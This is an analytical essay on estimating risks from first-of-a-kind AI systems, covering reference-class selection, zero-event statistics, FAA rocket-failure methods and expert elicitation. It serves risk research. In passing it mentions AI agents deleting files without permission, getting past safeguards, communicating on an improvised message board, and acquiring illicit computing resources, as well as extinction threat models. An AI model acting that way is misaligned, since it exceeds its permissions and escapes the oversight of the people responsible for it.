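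That leaves judgement, where estimates differ by orders of magnitude. A forecaster's track record may not show whom to trust on rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. Telling the two apart with confidence would take on the order of 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, the Brier score. It would take so many because their scores differ only on rare events, and then only by a tiny amount per forecast.

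The logarithmic score treats underestimates very differently, giving an infinite penalty to someone who assigned zero probability to an event that then happens. Unsure forecasters therefore have a reason to choose the higher end of their range. Hickman suggests checking who has been right about AI progress in the shorter run. That helps identify people who understand the technology, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare events.

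The essay makes a strong case against giving a government a single probability of extinction, but a weaker one for doing without numbers, since a government that ignores a risk is also acting on an estimate. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) takes a middle position. It accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, and argues that policymakers can express uncertainty with tools other than probability. The essay recommends choosing policies that help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk turns out to be negligible, but someone still has to specify that range.

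### The claim that "AI is different"

The opposite complaint is that people who worry about AI dismiss base rates too easily. The essay *but ai is different* says that they respond to any reassuring precedent by imagining a future system so capable that the comparison no longer holds. They may say that superintelligence lies outside every sample, assume that enough intelligence removes any obstacle, or describe the system so loosely that it can differ from past cases in whatever way the argument requires. No evidence can then count against the claim, and the essay attributes the huge spread in well-informed people's estimates more to this than to any disagreement about facts.

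A claimed difference between AI and past technologies can still be real. Electricity and television did not automate reasoning, but that is poor evidence that AI won't, since AI systems already do some of the work of reasoning and televisions never did. *AI is Not Normal Technology* criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor's broader view for inferring that AI is like past technologies because its effects arrive gradually. That doesn't follow, since a gradual change can still be unprecedented.

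Both sides use novelty to set aside base rates they dislike. The argument that extinction forecasts are unreliable also depends on AI-caused extinction being unlike any past event. This is consistent with the view that AI is an ordinary technology, because an ordinary technology can still have an unprecedented outcome.

Assessors can accept "AI is different" as a reason to drop a reference class if the person making the claim names the difference, explains which step towards the harm it changes, and says what observation would count against it. "The agent can run a thousand attacks at once, while each earlier attacker ran a few" meets this standard, because someone can check it and it affects the number of attacks but not the damage from each. "It will be smarter than us, so history is irrelevant" does not. People who say that AI is just another technology should also have to name an observation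 that would change their minds.

### Probabilities that depend on the framework

A 2026 essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that even a perfect reasoner could not find the one correct probability of such a catastrophe. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same value on the available evidence. Asteroid risk is canonical because new orbit measurements bring everyone's estimates closer together. For AI, people disagree about the mechanism that would cause a catastrophe, and the absence of one so far fits both the optimistic and the pessimistic accounts.

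Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two frameworks after new evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one framework divided by its probability under the other. Suppose framework A gives a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and framework B gives 0.1%. One assessor is 90% confident in A and 10% in B, so her estimate for the coming year is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.1%, or 0.91%. Another is 90% confident in B and 10% in A, so his estimate is 0.19%. A year without catastrophe has a probability of 99% under A and 99.9% under B, so each such year multiplies the odds of A over B by 0.991. After ten such years, her estimate is still 0.90% and his is 0.18%.

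Some events could even make the two assessors' estimates diverge. In the essay's example, an AI model finds many unknown software flaws. Under one framework, the assessor takes this as a sign that capabilities are outpacing control and raises the risk estimate, while under the other, the assessor takes it as a warning that will prompt governments to regulate and lowers the estimate.

The event being estimated can also be hard to define precisely. Some people define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no finite period of observation can rule out a later recovery. Two assessors who turn that definition into a precise test will classify some futures differently, so they will be estimating the probabilities of different events. An assessor can avoid much of this problem by choosing an outcome with a date and a measurable size, such as a million deaths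 within five years.

The essay overstates its case in saying that a thousand years of safe AI would not settle the matter. That would be true only if a safe history were equally likely under both frameworks. With the numbers above, a thousand safe years would change the odds from 9 to 1 in favour of A to about 950 to 1 against it. Researchers can also already test the frameworks' claims about how models learn and how institutions respond. But nobody setting a safety policy can wait centuries, so the essay is still right in practice that a few safe years do little to resolve a disagreement about mechanisms.

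As a remedy, it proposes that people with different frameworks agree in advance on a precursor, an observable event that would come before the catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates. One proposed precursor is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources by itself. Hickman also thinks that much of the value of forecasting extinction lies in identifying precursors. She imagines someone who estimates a one-in-a-million risk of AI-caused extinction and a 1% chance that a cyberattack using AI shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person might raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand.

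That increase is too large to be consistent. The probability of extinction after an attack can't exceed the original probability of extinction divided by the probability of the attack, which here is 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in 10,000. Assessors can use this rule to catch contradictions in their own estimates. Precursors also help assessors choose a reference class, because there are records of stolen computing resources and attacks on power grids but none of human extinction.

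### A procedure for choosing classes

None of these arguments identifies the right class for a first-of-a-kind system, but they do suggest how to keep the choice honest.

1. **Name several classes before looking up any base rates.** Four or five are usually manageable. The list should include a class that the assessor expects to give a high answer and one that should give a low answer, and it should carry a date.
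2. **Write down why each class fits and why it might not.** The notes should also say in which direction the class is likely to mislead. Freitas-Groff does this for all of his classes. He expects known extinction threats to give too low a figure because an AI might act on goals, and earlier inventions to give too high a figure because the formula ignores humanity's long survival.
3. **Report the result for every class.** If the assessor also gives an average, the weights and the averaging rule belong next to it.
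4. **Leave out each class in turn and see whether the decision changes.**

The table below applies the last step to the five arithmetic means from the extinction study. For simplicity, it weights the classes equally, though the study does not.

| Class left out | Arithmetic mean of the rest | Geometric mean of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 0.47% |
| Newly capable species | 1.6% | 0.24% |
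| Known extinction threats | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| Earlier inventions | 2.3% | 0.28% |
| AI incidents | 3.2% | 0.76% |
| Product defects | 2.7% | 0.32% |

Suppose a government will restrict a technology if its risk is above 2%. Using the arithmetic mean, it would restrict AI unless it left out the class of newly capable species. The decision therefore depends on whether the fate of other animals is a fair comparison, and the government should spend its remaining effort on that question instead of refining the estimate for product defects. If the limit were 1%, the government would restrict AI using the arithmetic mean, whichever class it left out. Using the geometric mean, it would restrict AI only if it left out known extinction threats.

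An estimate can pass this test and still be wrong, because all the classes could be biased in the same direction. If it fails, the average alone can't justify the decision.

### Spotting a class chosen for its answer

An assessor who already knows the base rates can pick a class to suit a conclusion, sometimes without noticing. The best way to check for this is to examine the boundaries of the class, such as its start date. Suppose a developer will release an agent only if the chance of a serious incident is below 5%, and reports 1 incident among 25 comparable releases since the start of 2025, or 4%. Going back one more year adds 5 releases and 2 incidents, which makes 3 in 30, or 10%. There may be a good reason to start in 2025, for instance if developers changed their safeguards that year. If the developer can't give such a reason, a reviewer should use the longer period or at least report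 both.

Reviewers should also ask which classes the assessor considered and dropped. A dated list from the first step of the procedure makes this easy to check. Without one, the reviewer can ask a colleague who hasn't seen the base rates to propose classes for the same system, and compare them with the classes in the assessment. If the assessment omits the colleague's obvious choices and they would have given a higher risk, the assessor should explain why they were left out.

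Including several versions of the same reference class can also skew an average. Five estimates based on ordinary software products, for example, should together get the weight of one estimate because they are not independent.

It also helps to compare an organisation's risk estimate with what it says elsewhere. A company might call its agent ordinary software when it estimates the risk and unprecedented when it addresses investors. The agent may fail in the same ways as other software and still have new capabilities, but then the company should be able to say which matters for the harm in question. Reviewers can ask the same of critics who compare the agent with nuclear weapons when they argue for regulation and with failed products when they argue that it doesn't work.

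## Bounding a risk from few or no past events

None of the earlier inventions in Freitas-Groff's study caused human extinction, so their base rate is zero. Zero is a poor estimate of the risk, because it would be the same whether the study covered five inventions or five thousand. But a record with no events is still evidence against a high risk. A rocket that failed half the time would have about a one-in-a-million chance of 20 successes in a row, while one that failed 2% of the time would have a 67% chance. So 20 successes practically rule out a failure rate of 50%, but not one of 2%.

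### Formulas for a record with no events

Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound, the assessor looks for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The shortcut, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 20 trials with no events, it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 14%. If the true rate were higher than the exact bound, 20 trials would produce at least one event more than 95% of the time.

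A best estimate, unlike a bound, requires a starting view of which rates are plausible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the outset. After n clean trials, each value gets a weight of (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability it gave to that record. The estimate is the weighted average, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2).

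Adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without, gives the same answer. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more initial weight on rates near 0 and 1. It adds half an event and half a non-event, which gives 0.5/(n + 1). With r events in the record, the two formulas become (r + 1)/(n + 2) and (r + 0.5)/(n + 1).

| Trials without an event | Laplace | Jeffreys | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
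|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% | none |
| 5 | 14% | 8.3% | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.50% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.30% | 0.3% |

When n is small, both estimates mostly reflect the starting assumption. With no trials at all, both are 50%, which may be tolerable as the chance that a new rocket will fail, but not as the chance that a new kind of software will kill everyone. Laplace's formula is for people who know nothing except the count. When he applied it to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, he added that anyone who understands why it rises should be far more confident than the formula suggests.

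It takes about 3,000 clean trials to bring the 95% bound down to one in a thousand. A developer with 20 clean releases who puts the chance of a serious accident below one in a thousand may be right, but the evidence for that has to come from outside those releases.

### Counting earlier inventions

Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys formula, which he writes as 1/(2 + 2n). He went through a list of historic inventions and picked those for which he could construct a story of how they might have caused a near-extinction catastrophe. Solving the formula for n gives the number of inventions behind each of his fifty-year estimates. The table also shows what the other formulas would give for the same counts.

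| Way of counting | Implied number of inventions | Jeffreys | Laplace | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| In distinct categories | 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 28% |
| Projected from the share of emerging technologies that seem threatening | 7 | 6.33% | 11% | 35% |

The tenfold difference comes only from how the inventions are counted. Each generation of a weapon adds to the evidence of safety if it counts as a separate invention, but most of that evidence disappears if all the generations count as one. The estimate also depends on the period. His lowest estimate for extinction within ten years of an invention is 0.54%, which implies about 91 inventions. The extra ten are presumably between ten and fifty years old.

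The count also determines how strong the record is as evidence against a belief about the risk. Suppose someone believes that each threatening invention has a 5% chance of causing extinction. The chance of surviving 81 of them would be 0.95⁸¹, or 1.6%, so the record would be strong evidence against that belief. If there had been only nine, the chance of surviving them all would be 63%, and the record would be very weak evidence against it.

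*Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* uses a long record of this kind to argue that the presence of technology can't by itself raise the risk far above the base rate, since people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe of the size it considers. This is a reasonable starting point for a typical technology, but it is less informative about one that differs from the others in a way that matters for the harm. The essay recommends using base rates to clarify what is actually new.

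### Failure rates for new rockets

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, requires operators to estimate a new rocket's chance of failure before its first launch. The current rules are in *Safety criteria* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations). If a vehicle has flown fewer than two times, the estimate must account for all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". Once the vehicle has flown twice, the estimate must account for all of its own flights.

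The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) describes one acceptable way to estimate the probability of failure for new rockets that fly only once. A proposal from 2000 would have assigned every new rocket design a failure probability of 31% for its first 15 flights and 10% for the next 15. The FAA replaced these fixed figures with a calculation based on the record of similar rockets.

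It considered five signs of similarity: the design, the development process, the team's experience, the operator's record with similar vehicles and the country. There were too few launches to sort by all five, but the developer's experience made a large difference. Between 1980 and 2002, developers who had never launched a rocket successfully had 8 failures in 11 attempts with new vehicles. Experienced developers, who had already produced at least one vehicle with a demonstrated failure probability of 33% or less, had 5 failures in 18 attempts.

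For a rocket's first two flights, the guide uses the upper limit of a 60% two-sided confidence interval, which leaves 20% on each side. For new developers, this is the failure rate that would give a 20% chance of 8 or fewer failures in 11 launches.

| Developers | Failures | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 8 of 11 | 73% | 86% |
| Experienced | 5 of 18 | 28% | 40% |
| Both groups combined | 13 of 29 | 45% | 54% |

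Combining the groups would make new developers look much safer than their record and experienced ones more dangerous.

The choice between an 86% and a 40% chance of failure affects what an operator may do. The eCFR rules limit expected casualties among the general public to 0.0001 per launch. If only failures endanger the public, a rocket with an 86% chance of failure may cause at most 0.0001 / 0.86, or about 0.00012, expected casualties per failure, compared with 0.00025 for a rocket with a 40% chance. The new developer therefore needs a route on which a failure would hurt about half as many people on average.

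The rules also limit the harm from a failure in a way that doesn't depend entirely on knowing the failure rate. Unless the operator can abort the flight or has demonstrated enough reliability, no reasonably foreseeable type of failure may cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happens. An AI developer who can't estimate the chance of an accident could similarly limit the damage from one, for example by restricting which systems an agent can reach.

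After a rocket's second flight, the 2005 guide switches to the rocket's own record and uses the midpoint of the interval instead of the upper limit. The estimated failure probability is 28% after two successes, 50% after one success and one failure, and 72% after two failures. A new developer's estimate would therefore fall from 86% to 28% after two successes. The FAA also accepts Laplace's formula at this stage, which gives 25% for the same record. Two outside reviews found the approach technically valid given the practical constraints. One review team noted that parts of it were less rigorous than classical statistics, but that the data were too scarce for full rigour.

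Counting variants of existing rockets as new gives a much lower failure rate for experienced developers. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, found 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of American rockets, or 10%. They counted a rocket as new if it had, for example, a different upper stage or arrangement of boosters. Such variants share many parts with rockets that have already flown, which probably explains much of the difference from the FAA's 28%, though the two samples also cover different countries and years. The assessor of a new AI model similarly has to decide whether to treat it as a new system or as a variant of an earlier one.

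Cross and Vesely also warn that probabilistic risk assessment, which splits an accident into steps, has historically underestimated the failure rates of early flights. Engineers typically model a mature rocket, after testing and flights have removed many design and installation errors. An average rocket's first flight can be ten times as likely to fail as a flight of the mature version. Someone who splits an AI risk into steps could make the same mistake by taking each step's probability from a product that has been in use for years.

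### Deciding which earlier flights count

A later draft circular, the FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, covers reusable vehicles as well and has more to say about similarity. It recommends choosing the criteria, applying them to past vehicles, checking that they make a difference and then, if necessary, giving each flight a weight. The criteria fall into three groups:

- **The vehicle:** its propellants, control system and heat shield, its own history and the maturity of its technology.
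- **The approach to reliability:** for instance, developers who "fail fast" tend to have more failures in early flights than those who try to fix weaknesses before launch.
- **The organisation:** its safety culture, audits, training, staff turnover and relevant experience. Experience with amateur rockets does not count towards an orbital one.

A weight of 0 means a past flight is not at all similar to a flight of the new vehicle, and a weight of 1 means it is equivalent. An operator who gives 14 past flights a weight of 0.5 each counts them as seven. The weight should be lower when little public information exists about a past vehicle, because the operator can't be sure how similar it was.

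To check whether a criterion matters, the operator can compare the range of plausible failure rates in each group. The draft uses the Jeffreys prior, under which the failure rate of a group with r failures and s successes follows a beta distribution with parameters r + 0.5 and s + 0.5. Its example covers 67 flights, the first two flights of new vehicles by new operators, and divides them into three groups based on combinations of whether the operator had ever built a rocket and whether the vehicle used a brand-new engine. The 90% ranges below come from the beta distributions.

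| Group | Failures | Failure rate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new operators | 19 of 67 | 28% | 20% to 38% |
| "High" | 10 of 14 | 71% | 50% to 87% |
| "Medium" | 4 of 27 | 15% | 6% to 29% |
| "Low" | 5 of 26 | 19% | 9% to 34% |

The "high" group clearly differs from the others. The "medium" and "low" groups overlap so much that the draft does not distinguish between them, and the "low" group failed slightly more often than the "medium" group. An operator in the "high" group who used the overall rate of 28% would underestimate the risk by more than half.

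Trying enough ways of dividing the data will eventually produce a group that stands out by chance. The FAA therefore wants a logical reason for each criterion, and gives separating every fourth flight from the rest as an example that has none. Chance is unlikely to explain the "high" group, because 14 flights picked at random from the 67 would include ten or more failures only about once in 5,000 draws. Splitting AI releases this way would often be impossible, because the range for a group of three or four releases is so wide that it overlaps with every other group's.

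### Adding the system's own record

The 2005 guide stops using the flights of similar vehicles after the new vehicle has flown twice. The draft normally keeps those flights and adds the new vehicle's flights to them, on the grounds that a few flights alone leave too much uncertainty. The operator may remove the similar vehicles' flights only when the new vehicle has a substantial record of its own that is demonstrably different from theirs.

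Suppose a new rocket belongs to the "high" group. With full weight, the starting estimate is 10.5 / 15, or 70%. Each success adds one to the denominator, so after three successes the estimate is 10.5 / 18, or 58%. With lower weights, the rocket's own flights change the estimate more.

| Weight of the 14 similar flights | Before the first flight | After 3 successes | After 10 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
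| 1 | 70% | 58% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 50% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 28% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 13% | 4.5% |

The choice between full weight and a weight of 0.1 hardly affects the first estimate, but after ten successes it changes the estimate more than threefold. An operator could therefore pick a low weight that looks harmless at the start and later get a lot of credit for a short record. As with reference classes, it helps to write down the weight and the reason for it before the results come in.

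Cross and Vesely let the estimate fall much faster. For a hypothetical rocket with more engines than average, their estimate starts at 13.4% and falls to 7.0% after one success and 1.3% after ten. These figures fit a formula in which the whole historical record counts as only about one flight. If each of the 151 flights in their database had full weight, ten successes would lower the estimate only from 10.2% to 9.6%. Their approach is partly justified because developers find and fix defects during early flights, and failures in their data became roughly random after ten flights. They also allow a lower first-flight estimate when a careful developer uses parts that have already flown. In their example it drops from 13.4% to about 9%, but they caution that new technology can fail in ways nobody has seen.

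The draft also includes a test for when the operator should re-examine the method. When a failure occurs, the operator counts the flights since the previous failure and compares this gap with a limit of 1 / (1.5 × P), where P is the predicted probability of failure. If the gap is shorter than the limit, the prediction may be too low. In the draft's example, a rocket's first stage fails on flights 3 and 40, and the prediction for flight 40 was 5%. The limit is 1 / (1.5 × 0.05), or 13.3 flights, and the gap is 37, so the operator doesn't need to re-examine the method. If the first stage had also failed on flight 30, the gap would have been only 10 flights, and the operator would have had to re-examine the choice of similar vehicles, the weights and so on.

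This test is easy to set off. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the next failure comes within 13 flights 49% of the time, and if the rate is 10%, 75% of the time. The FAA intends the test as a checkpoint, so frequent false alarms are acceptable. Its main weakness for AI is that it requires two failures. For a harm that must not happen even once, an equivalent test would have to use smaller events, such as an agent getting past one of several safeguards.

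### Applying the method to AI

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that AI-caused extinction has no reference class. Even if that is right, these formulas can still be useful for harms that could occur in everyday use. If a developer gives one fixed model 3,000 test tasks and it never deletes a file without permission, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such deletions is 0.1% per task. But this bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. The FAA's 2005 guide includes a warning example from the space shuttle. Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle's booster seals leaked hot gas more often in cold weather, and a flight count that ignored temperature would have missed this pattern.

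The confidence limits are much less suited to releases of new models. They assume, in the guide's words, "a repeatable process that remains unchanged", whereas developers release new models because they are more capable than the old ones. Suppose that 20 releases have gone well. If every release had the same 10% risk, the chance of that record would be 12%, so the record would be some evidence against a risk that high. But suppose instead that the risk doubles with each release and has reached 5% for the twentieth. The chance of 20 clean releases is then about 90%, so an assessor would probably see a clean record and get no warning from it that the next release has a 10% risk.

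Under the FAA's draft, whether past flights still count after such changes depends on whether they still describe the same vehicle. Refining the guidance algorithms should not make past flights less relevant, but significantly upgrading a stage can, as can combining stages and a guidance system that have flown before but never together. By that standard, if a familiar AI model gets new tools and starts working with copies of itself, at least part of its record would no longer apply. A much more capable model would have almost no relevant record, so its developer would have to rely on the records of similar systems.

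Wider use can also raise the total risk, even when the model stays the same. If an agent has completed a million tasks without a serious incident, the upper bound is 3 in a million per task. If customers give it 50 million tasks next year, that bound allows up to 150 incidents. Freitas-Groff found a similar effect when estimating extinction risk. When he assumed that each additional AI system adds a constant risk, and counted every company, patent or publication as a system, his estimate was one or two orders of magnitude higher than when he treated the invention of superhuman AI as a single event. He acknowledges that treating the risks as independent is an unrealistic simplification. Copies of a model share flaws, so they may all behave well for a long time and then fail together.

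A record may also show no harms only because they have not come to light. If a share d of harms becomes known, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). For 1,000 deployments without a reported harm, the bound is 0.3% if every harm becomes known, but 1.5% if only one in five does. Delays in discovering harms also raise the bound. In Freitas-Groff's data on cars and drugs, essentially all defects came to light within the first ten years, and few AI models stay in use nearly that long. Assessors should therefore count only deployments old enough for the harm to have come to light, or at least reduce n to allow for the delay.

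One remedy is to count near misses. Under the eCFR rules, a launch that did not harm the public can still count as a failure if it had an anomaly that could send debris outside the planned path on a future mission. The draft circular also allows partial failures. If a booster is lost after landing because of a fuel leak that could have destroyed it during two earlier burns, the operator may score half a failure for each of those burns. An AI developer with a similar rule would have scored the agents' improvised message board in May 2026 as at least a partial failure, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

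Near misses matter most for extinction, because a catastrophe that removes all observers can't appear in anyone's record. In a hypothetical example, 2,000 worlds each produce 50 dangerous inventions. In half of them, every invention has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and in the other half the chance is 0.1%. About 5 of the riskier worlds survive, compared with about 951 of the safer ones. Historians in all the surviving worlds find the same record of 50 inventions and no extinctions, so they can't tell from the count alone which kind of world they live in.

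This is an observation selection effect, because the process that produced the data also determined who could observe them. Survival may still be evidence of safety. In the example, nearly 200 times as many safe worlds as risky ones survive, so a historian might conclude that hers is probably safe. Others object that she could never have observed her world's destruction, so her survival doesn't test whether her world is safe. Freitas-Groff's 81 inventions are good evidence of low risk on the historian's view and almost none on the other, and the zero-event formulas don't show which view is right.

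The selection effect is much weaker for disasters that leave most people alive. If an invention had killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would have recorded it. The absence of such disasters is therefore better evidence of low risk than the absence of extinction, but it is evidence about extinction risk only if the smaller disasters would have had the same causes. A milder form of selection can affect ordinary incident data. If developers tend to go out of business after a serious accident, a survey of the remaining companies will undercount accidents.

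## Asking experts and adjusting their answers for novelty

A record with few or no events is compatible with a wide range of risks, and a much more capable model may have no relevant record. In either case, assessors turn to specialists who understand how the harm could happen. One specialist can give an estimate in minutes, but the assessor won't know whether another would have given a very different one. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* describes it as best practice to ask a diverse group, whose members can share information and cross-examine each other's reasoning. In a structured elicitation, the assessor defines the quantity, chooses and trains a panel, collects private estimates, lets the panel discuss them, then collects revised estimates and combines them.

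### From a question to a group estimate

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this on one step of a cyberattack. They asked how likely a hypothetical criminal group that had already tricked its way into a large company would be to develop and deploy working malware there. Professional forecasters in another study had put the probability at 25% without AI. To describe how capable the criminals' AI was, the researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles with known solving times for the fastest human team. They picked five puzzles that had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours, and for each one asked for the criminals' chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest their language model could reliably solve.

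Even this definition was incomplete. Panel members asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and how good they were at using language models. Some assumed that the model solved the puzzle every time, while others assumed that it needed several attempts. The researchers later discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question. In subsequent work, the researchers specified that the model solves the task more than nine times out of ten.

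Finding a panel was also hard. The researchers invited 20 specialists and 11 accepted, but two of them couldn't attend and two left after an hour. Excluding the two who misread the question, five people remained for the three hardest puzzles. The researchers had split the panel into two groups because groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion.

Each puzzle took 15 minutes. Panel members spent half of that reading and writing down a private estimate, five minutes discussing it with their group, and the rest revising it. They estimated privately first so that nobody would just adjust the first number they heard. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to produce a consensus, and it can correct large errors. For the easiest puzzle, one person started at 75% while everyone else was between 25% and 35%. After the discussion,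 that person's estimate was 30%.

The final estimates show a less welcome effect:

| Human solving time of the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% to 29% | 25.5% to 30% |
| 42 minutes | 35% to 45% | 27% to 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32% to 45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55% to 60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% to 75% | 38% |

Group A's estimates for the four-hour puzzle ranged from 40% to 60% in private and from 55% to 60% after discussion. Group B's two members ended up with the same number. With only one group, the researchers would have reported either about 72% or 38% for the hardest puzzle, and the small spread would have made either estimate look reliable. Experts who agree after talking to each other should not count as independent sources.

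The groups disagreed about what the puzzles measure. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were isolated problems, while real malware development is messy and involves many connected problems. Overall, Murray and colleagues put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. They showed participants the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some participants said they felt some pressure to raise their estimate each time.

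### The four IDEA questions

The pilot followed a protocol called IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The standard reference for it is the guide by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. The pilot's participants gave a single probability each time, but the full version has four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
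2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The last question is meant to reduce overconfidence. Experts choose a range first and then say how sure they are of it, even if that is only 70%, instead of having to produce a 90% range.

Because experts choose different confidence levels, the assessor has to convert their ranges to a common one before comparing them. The usual conversion stretches each side of the range in proportion. For a stated confidence of c%, the 90% range is

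low = best − (best − lowest) × 90/c
high = best + (highest − best) × 90/c.

Suppose an expert's best guess is 5%, and the expert is 70% confident that the risk is between 2% and 12%. The stretching factor is 90/70, or about 1.29. The new lower end is 5 − 3 × 1.29, or about 1.1%, and the new upper end is 5 + 7 × 1.29, or about 14%.

This calculation assumes that every extra point of width adds the same amount of confidence. Most people consider extreme values less likely, so going from 70% to 90% confidence requires a wider range than the calculation gives. If each side of the range followed a bell curve, the factor would be about 1.59 and the range would be 0.2% to 16%. Proportional stretching can also produce impossible values. With a lowest value of 1% and a confidence of 60%, the lower end would be −1%, and the assessor would have to replace it with zero.

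The conversion also assumes that the expert's stated confidence is accurate. If experts who say they are 70% sure are right only half the time, their converted ranges will still be too narrow. So the conversion makes ranges comparable, but it doesn't correct for overconfidence or novelty.

Researchers have tested IDEA on questions whose answers later became known. In the case study in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 participants in eight groups estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by developers of the protocol, reports that it helped groups predict accurately which research findings would replicate. These results are good evidence for the procedure, but weaker evidence that a panel can judge a system unlike any it has seen, because people have long experience of observing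 reefs and repeating experiments.

### Estimating a whole attack

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues applied the full protocol to a complete type of attack, in which an organised criminal group demands ransom from a small or medium-sized business. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The model of the attack had ten factors, such as the number of criminal groups and the chance of getting through each step. Experts estimated each factor for five levels of AI ability, so each person gave 50 sets of answers per round. To save time, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

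According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, one such attack model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. The experts first get forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, then question the experts' reasoning in the discussion.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This may partly reflect real uncertainty about what a more capable AI would allow, but estimates of quantities like the number of attackers can also spread further because they have no upper limit like the 100% limit on probabilities.

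The experts also left more room for extreme outcomes at the highest level of ability, which no existing AI had reached. They were right to leave more, but they may still have left too little. The respondents in Kahneman and Tversky's study also widened their ranges for less familiar distances, but not by enough.

An expert whose estimate is far from the rest of the panel's, despite having the same evidence, has a reason to be less certain. Murray and colleagues measured whether each expert gave wider ranges on questions where their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.38 on average but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some hardly took disagreement into account. This tests consistency, not accuracy, since all nine experts could be far from the truth.

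A few answers look like mistakes. One expert apparently ignored the figure without AI and gave a value only a third of it. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of ability. Someone who has to fill in 50 sets of answers twice will probably make some mistakes, so an assessor should check for such answers and ask the experts about them before combining the answers.

The researchers also tested whether expert review catches errors in the figures without AI. They deliberately changed three of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with the explanations, and gave the model to one reviewer. One change raised the chance that attackers manage to run their code on the victim's computers from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. He questioned all three values, but the researchers had warned him that some might be false. About one, he said only that the estimates felt "a little high",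 and a reviewer without the warning could easily let that one pass.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Murray and colleagues gave all nine experts equal weight. In the 1980s, the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed questions". These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the assessor knows, or soon will, but the experts do not.

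For each seed question, experts give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. Over many questions, a calibrated expert would find 5% of the true answers below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest. The assessor compares these shares, p, with the expert's actual shares, s, by calculating

2n × Σ s ln(s/p),

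where n is the number of questions and the sum covers the four intervals. The accuracy score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance, which a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom gives approximately. Here are two hypothetical experts who have each answered ten seed questions:

| | Below the lowest value | Lower middle | Upper middle | Above the highest value | Accuracy score |
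|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if calibrated | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Ruth | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Omar | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

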